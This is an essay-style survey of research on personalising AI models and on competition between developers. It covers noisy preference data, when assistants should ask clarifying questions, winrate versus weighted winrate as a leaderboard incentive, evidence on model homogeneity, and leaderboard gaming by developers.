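The sushi study can't show that real diners would benefit, because its errors were simulated. Song and colleagues couldn't tell from the data whether people had different tastes or had misreported the same taste, so they treated every reported ranking as true and then added random errors. They know of no dataset that cleanly separates differences in taste from errors.

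The model also assumes that all users value their first choice by the same amount, their second choice by the same amount, and so on. This excludes the hardest case for aggregation, in which a minority cares much more than the majority. The designer is also assumed to know how common each ranking is, but a real system would have to learn this from the same noisy choices. Finally, the model assumes that the order of the menu doesn't affect users, which Song and colleagues say is almost certainly false. Donahue's own work on anchoring, in which it turned a gain from collaboration into a loss, suggests that the order could matter a lot.

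Flanigan and Si (2026) identify a deeper problem with treating inconsistency as error. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, they argue that a person may hold conflicting values. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit their mother or a thousand strangers may not reach an answer they fully endorse. If researchers force a choice, the person may answer arbitrarily, and the data will look like noise.

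Flanigan and Si therefore record the evidence for each option separately. Someone whose values support one option with a strength of 0.05 and the other with 0.04 barely cares which is chosen, while someone with strengths of 0.45 and 0.44 is torn. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.01 in both cases, so it predicts the same nearly even split. In simulations, forcing conflicted people to answer caused errors in what the learner inferred, which were large by some measures and modest by others. Letting them report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

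Applying this to menus is an interpretation, but it changes what the route example means. Removing the second route helps Alice if she sometimes picks it by mistake. But if she is torn because one route is faster and the other is safer, removing one makes her choices consistent by deciding for her. She picks the first route 90% of the time in both cases, so a designer couldn't tell them apart from her choices alone. The designer would have to ask her, or check whether she regrets her choice once she knows more about the routes.

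Song and colleagues' advice depends on this distinction. They suggest that designers concentrate on alignment where people know what they want, as with political opinions, and worry about it less where people choose noisily, as with films or items on a menu. Personalising an assistant in the second case may even do harm, and users may sometimes have reason to avoid it. This advice is sensible if noise means error, but people can be inconsistent about serious questions too. In an experiment in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), people saw each choice between two values twice, with the options reversed the second time. When the choice was between honesty and equity, 26.7% changed their answer. The paper treats a change as a sign that someone is nearly indifferent, but on Flanigan and Si's account they could equally be torn. If so, their inconsistency is a poor reason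 to give them an assistant that ranks those values differently.

### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant that can hold a conversation can ask users about their preferences instead of inferring them all from past choices. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan study a tool that must fill in details a user has left out, such as the activities in a holiday plan. It can ask about some details and guess the rest. Their model has two groups of users with opposite patterns of preferences, although individuals depart from their group's pattern at random. The user's score is the number of details minus the number of questions and the number of wrong guesses.

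Suppose there are ten details, the groups are equally large, and each person departs from their group's pattern on 10% of details. If the tool asks no questions, it gets half the details right on average, for a score of 5. Asking one question usually reveals the user's group and raises the average score to about 7.4. Further questions lower the average, because the penalty for asking is larger than the benefit of the answer.

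Now suppose one group has 90% of the users. If the tool always guesses the majority pattern and asks no questions, the average score is 8.2. Asking one question would lower it to about 7.4, so a tool that maximises the average asks none. But that average combines a score of 9 for a typical member of the majority with a score of 1 for a typical member of the minority. The tool has no preference between the groups, but its guess favours the majority because any given user is more likely to belong to it.

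Park and colleagues then gave more weight to users with low scores. The best tool now mixes details from both groups' patterns instead of committing to one. It may also ask more questions, up to a point. If only the worst possible outcome counts, questions don't help, because the tool guesses every remaining detail wrong for the unluckiest user, who scores zero however many questions it asks.

That last result depends on counting a question as heavily as a wrong guess. Park and colleagues also tested the sushi data with all ten kinds, treating each person's top two as the ones they liked and counting each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average score. With a strong aversion to inequality the best number was nine, and with a stronger one it was all ten. Asking about all ten now gives every user a score of 7 rather than zero, so it protects the worst-off. A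 designer would need to know how much users dislike answering questions before choosing how many to ask.

Under OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should usually attempt the task and mention that more information would help, unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the request is too unclear. This saves time for most users, and correcting a draft may be easier than answering questions in advance. But if the first attempt follows the most common preferences, people with unusual ones will have to do most of the correcting. The rule covers how mistakes affect the user in the conversation, and Park and colleagues' results suggest also checking which users are affected most often.

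Their model assumes that users answer accurately, that questions are equally burdensome for everyone, and that the tool has accurate information about how preferences vary across the population. The first assumption is doubtful for a visitor planning a trip to an unfamiliar city. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay and two co-authors, 2026) attributes the failures of item-finding assistants to conversations that teach users too little about what they want. For a visitor like this, a question that explains the options could be more useful than the model allows, because the visitor also learns from it.

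## Does competition between AI developers serve users?

If one assistant can't suit everyone, several developers might together serve everyone, each covering people or tasks that the others neglect. Whether they will depends on what they compete for. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study developers who want a high winrate, the probability that users choose a model's answer over its rivals'. Public leaderboards and competition for market share both reward something like this. Users can pick a different model for each task or leave the choice to a router, a program that sends each request to the model it rates best, but both users and routers make mistakes.

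### How a better model can hurt users

In the paper's main setup, each AI model's answer to a task has a value, and users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with every value divided by a noise level τ. When τ is higher, users make more mistakes.

Suppose τ is 1, one model's answer is worth 5 and a rival's is worth 1. Users pick the rival less than 2% of the time, so they get about 4.92 on average. If the rival's developer improves its answer to 4, users pick it 27% of the time and their average falls to 4.73, because they mistake it for the best answer much more often. Raising the rival's value from 1 lowers the average until that value reaches about 3.7, and users don't recover their loss until it reaches about 4.8. In general, a small improvement to a model hurts users when the model's value is more than τ below the average they currently get.

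Donahue and Raghavan proved that improving a model can hurt users under any rule in which the chance of picking an answer is proportional to a smooth, increasing function of its own value. They constructed another rule, based on the gaps between pairs of values, under which improvement never hurts. But under mild conditions, no rule guarantees both that improving a model never hurts users and that adding one never does. Adding a terrible model is harmless only if users never pick it. If its developer keeps improving it, users must start picking it while it is still the worst, which lowers the average value they get.

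A new model can leave users worse off even if it is better overall than every existing model. If one model is worth 8 and 5 on two tasks and another is worth 5 and 8, users can switch between them. When τ is 2, adding a third model worth 6 and 8.1 lowers users' total from 14.91 to just under 14.9. The third model would be the best choice for someone who used only one model, but here its main effect is to draw some users away from the better specialist on the first task.

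These harms depend on treating noise as error. Donahue and Raghavan cite a 1981 result by Small and Rosen that improvement always helps if the noise is part of what people value. In that case, raising the rival from 1 to 4 increases the average benefit from about 5.02 to 5.31. Donahue and Raghavan think error is the better assumption for AI answers, which is plausible for a coding problem with a right answer but much less so for a poem.

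### What developers build to win

Suppose a newcomer has 12 units of value to divide between two tasks, perhaps by deciding what training data to buy. An incumbent provides 5 units on each task, and τ is again 1.

| | Even split (6 and 6) | Specialising (12 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's average winrate | 73% | 50% |
| Users' total value | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| Newcomer's winrate × value, summed over tasks | 8.8 | 12.0 |

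Users would get 10 from the incumbent alone, so they gain far more if the newcomer specialises. But a developer seeking a high winrate splits the units evenly, because a narrow win counts as much as a huge one. More careful users wouldn't change this. If users never made mistakes, they would choose the newcomer every time under the even split and get 12, but only half the time if it specialised, and get 17.

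A weaker newcomer with 8 units would specialise, because that wins 48% of choices and an even split wins only 27%. The threshold for switching to an even split is 10 units, which is the incumbent's own total. By the paper's formula, facing three incumbents worth 5 on each task instead of one would raise the threshold to about 12.2, so the newcomer with 12 units would also specialise.

For any number of tasks T, Donahue and Raghavan proved that a newcomer must equalise its winrate across tasks if its total value V satisfies

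V ≥ 2Tτ × max over tasks of log Σ exp(v/τ),

where the sum covers the existing models' values v on a task. The logarithm, multiplied by τ, is roughly the value of the best existing answer, plus a bit more when several are close. In the example, the theorem requires 20 units, twice the true threshold, so it understates how easily winrate produces all-rounders. Equal winrates don't always mean equal values, since the newcomer needs better answers where its rivals are stronger.

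Developers of existing models face similar incentives when they make small improvements. If one of two competing models wins a task with probability p, a small improvement by either developer raises its win rate in proportion to p(1 − p). Both therefore work on the task where they are most evenly matched. Users would benefit most if the two developers ranked the tasks in opposite orders.

### Rewarding value as well as wins

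Donahue and Raghavan propose weighted winrate, which multiplies a model's winrate by the value of its answer. In the example, specialising scores higher on this measure, by 12.0 to 8.8. A newcomer maximising weighted winrate always puts everything into the task with the weakest competition. If the newcomer is strong enough for the theorem above to apply, users do strictly better than they would if it maximised plain winrate. This isn't guaranteed in general for weaker newcomers.

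When two developers make small changes to existing models, weighted winrate can serve users worse than plain winrate. In the paper's example, one model is worth 74.3 and 16.45 on two tasks and the other is worth 70.4 and 14.34. Plain winrate leads both developers to improve the second task, and users gain 1.00 per unit of improvement. Weighted winrate leads the stronger developer to improve the first task and the weaker to improve the second, and users gain only about 0.96. The weaker model is so far behind that improving it on either task hurts users. Donahue and Raghavan proved that weighted winrate can do worse only when one developer's improvements would hurt users on both tasks.

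The researchers tested the theory on MT-Bench-101, a 2024 benchmark that scores models out of 10 on each of 13 conversational tasks. They simulated a new model with 120 points to divide among the tasks, competing against the three weakest models. Maximising winrate gave it scores between about 6 and 10. Maximising weighted winrate gave it 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the thirteenth, and users did much better overall. In a test of small improvements for every pair of models, weighted winrate was never worse for users than winrate. But these are old models, and the researchers left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because those two beat the others on almost every task. The test also assumes that a developer can move points freely between tasks, which is doubtful, since training a model to reason well about one subject often helps with others.

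Using weighted winrate on a leaderboard would require people to rate answers as well as compare them. Donahue and Raghavan acknowledge that people are often bad at rating, which is one reason leaderboards rely on comparisons, and that other mechanisms could work better if ratings are too noisy or expensive. Ratings would also make it easier for people to exaggerate their preferences, as strategic raters do in RLHF. Donahue and Raghavan note that weighted winrate resembles revenue, so a developer that can charge more for better answers may already have some reason to specialise. A developer that charges a flat subscription has much less reason to do so.

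Weighted winrate also doesn't reward weak models for declining to answer. A worthless answer and no answer both score zero, but users who judge answers imperfectly sometimes pick the worthless one. Rewarding models for declining could leave users without an answer if many models decline the same task. Specialized models help only people who can consider many models, so someone who wants one assistant for everything may be better off with a generalist.

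### If the tasks are groups of people

In Donahue and Raghavan's model, an answer has the same value for everyone, so users never disagree about which answers are good. The paper does not interpret each task as a group of users with its own needs, and doing so would make specialising look much less attractive.

In the example with 12 units, each group starts with 5 from the incumbent. If the newcomer splits its effort evenly, each group gets about 5.73. If it specialises, the first group gets 11.99 and the second falls to 4.97, because some of its members pick the newcomer's worthless answer by mistake. The total is much higher, but there is no uplift because the second group is worse off than before. Anyone who prioritises the worst-off group should prefer the even split, which is what plain winrate rewards.

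A second newcomer might then serve the neglected group, where competition is weaker. This works when the groups are the same size. But suppose one group has 90% of users and the other has 10%, and developers count every user equally. The first newcomer to serve the majority gets a weighted winrate of about 0.9 × 12, or 10.8, which later ones share. Serving the minority is worth only about 1.2. If each newcomer has 12 units and takes the best option available, about nine will serve the majority before one does better by serving the minority. Plain winrate gives the same result. Changing the metric therefore doesn't help groups too small to be worth a developer's effort. Someone would have to pay for their model or require developers to serve them.

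*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) supports this worry with a market model that does include different types of user. Competing platforms choose which AI model to offer from a common pool. In one example, two platforms first offer different models, and average welfare is 0.85. When a uniformly strong model is added to the pool, both platforms switch to it, and average welfare falls to 0.84 because minority types of user are worse off. Adding more platforms doesn't necessarily help either, since some may adopt weaker models to avoid direct competition.

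### Are AI models becoming more alike?

If developers converge, their models should be similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared how more than 70 language models answered open-ended questions and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, and their answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

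*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. The answers were therefore concentrated on one idea rather than two. Time was also among the least varied of the paper's 12 topics.

Their more important objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared pairs of answers to the same question with pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the original paper's threshold for strong similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison, so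 we don't know whether people would vary more.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and style. It found that the models' answers were mostly similar in content but worded differently. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more like one another. Answers from different models became less alike on most of the measures that changed significantly, although their overall meaning converged.

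This is only weak evidence for Donahue and Raghavan's account. Their theory is about which tasks a model does well, and two models can write similar metaphors while one is much better at law. Similar answers could also come from similar training data, even if developers never looked at a leaderboard. A better test would check whether models' strengths across tasks converge more when developers compete for winrate than when developers are paid for quality.

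### What leaderboards reward in practice

Scores on real leaderboards differ from the winrate used in the theory. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) points out that when models' strengths vary by category, a single Bradley–Terry score for each model may be unable to reproduce their average winrates. A developer could therefore improve its model's average winrate without an equivalent rise in the published score.

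Developers can also raise their leaderboard scores without improving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, equivalent on the usual Elo scale to winning 64% of comparisons instead of 50%. The researchers also submitted variants to the real leaderboard and found large gains even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

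*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) shows that publishing every result wouldn't solve this. Votes are noisy, so each copy of a competitive model gives its developer another chance at first place. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or about 53%. Users gain nothing from the copies. Weighted winrate wouldn't remove this incentive by itself, because a copy can still come first by luck.

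### Why Collina and colleagues are more optimistic

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They study a user who consults several AI tools, each with goals that differ from the user's. Their central assumption is that some weighted average of the tools' goals comes close to the user's.

Suppose a doctor values drug X at 0.6 and drug Y at 0.5. One company's AI values them at 0.8 and 0.3, and another's values them at 0.4 and 0.7. The average of the two AIs' values matches the doctor's, but the second AI alone would steer the doctor to Y. If the doctor were about to choose Y, the first company would gain by revealing the evidence for X. The general proof works the same way. If users do worse than they would with a perfectly aligned AI, at least one developer would gain by making its AI behave like a perfectly aligned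 one, so the situation can't be stable.

Collina and colleagues proved that in any stable outcome, the user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, provided such an AI could teach the user the best action. The loss is at most twice the error in the weighted average. They also proved a similar result, without the teaching condition, for users who test every AI and then commit to the best one.

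The optimism comes from different assumptions about developers and users. In Collina and colleagues' theory, developers care about what users end up doing, rather than how often users pick their AI. They can also make an AI fully helpful without giving up quality elsewhere, whereas developers in Donahue and Raghavan's theory have limited effort to divide between tasks. In Collina and colleagues' main results, users know how each AI behaves and respond well to it, although one result allows for noisy final decisions. These assumptions suit biased advice from capable systems better than gaps in what those systems can do.

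The evidence for the central assumption is promising but limited. In one test, a prompted language model stood in for a person judging ethical scenarios, and the AIs were the same model with reworded prompts, so their differences were likely to average out. A harder test used real people's answers to opinion polls, and weighted averages of language models' answers matched them better than any single model did. The best average can never do worse than the best single model, since it can put all the weight on that model. The important result is therefore the size of the improvement, which Collina and colleagues describe as substantial.

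Their assumption is easier to satisfy when the available AIs differ more. If both companies in the drug example favoured Y, no weighted average would match the doctor's view, and neither would have a reason to reveal the evidence for X. The same problem would arise for a minority whose interests every developer undervalued. Competition for winrate could make this problem more likely if developers also copied each other's goals, but Donahue and Raghavan's results concern convergence in what models do well, not in what developers want.
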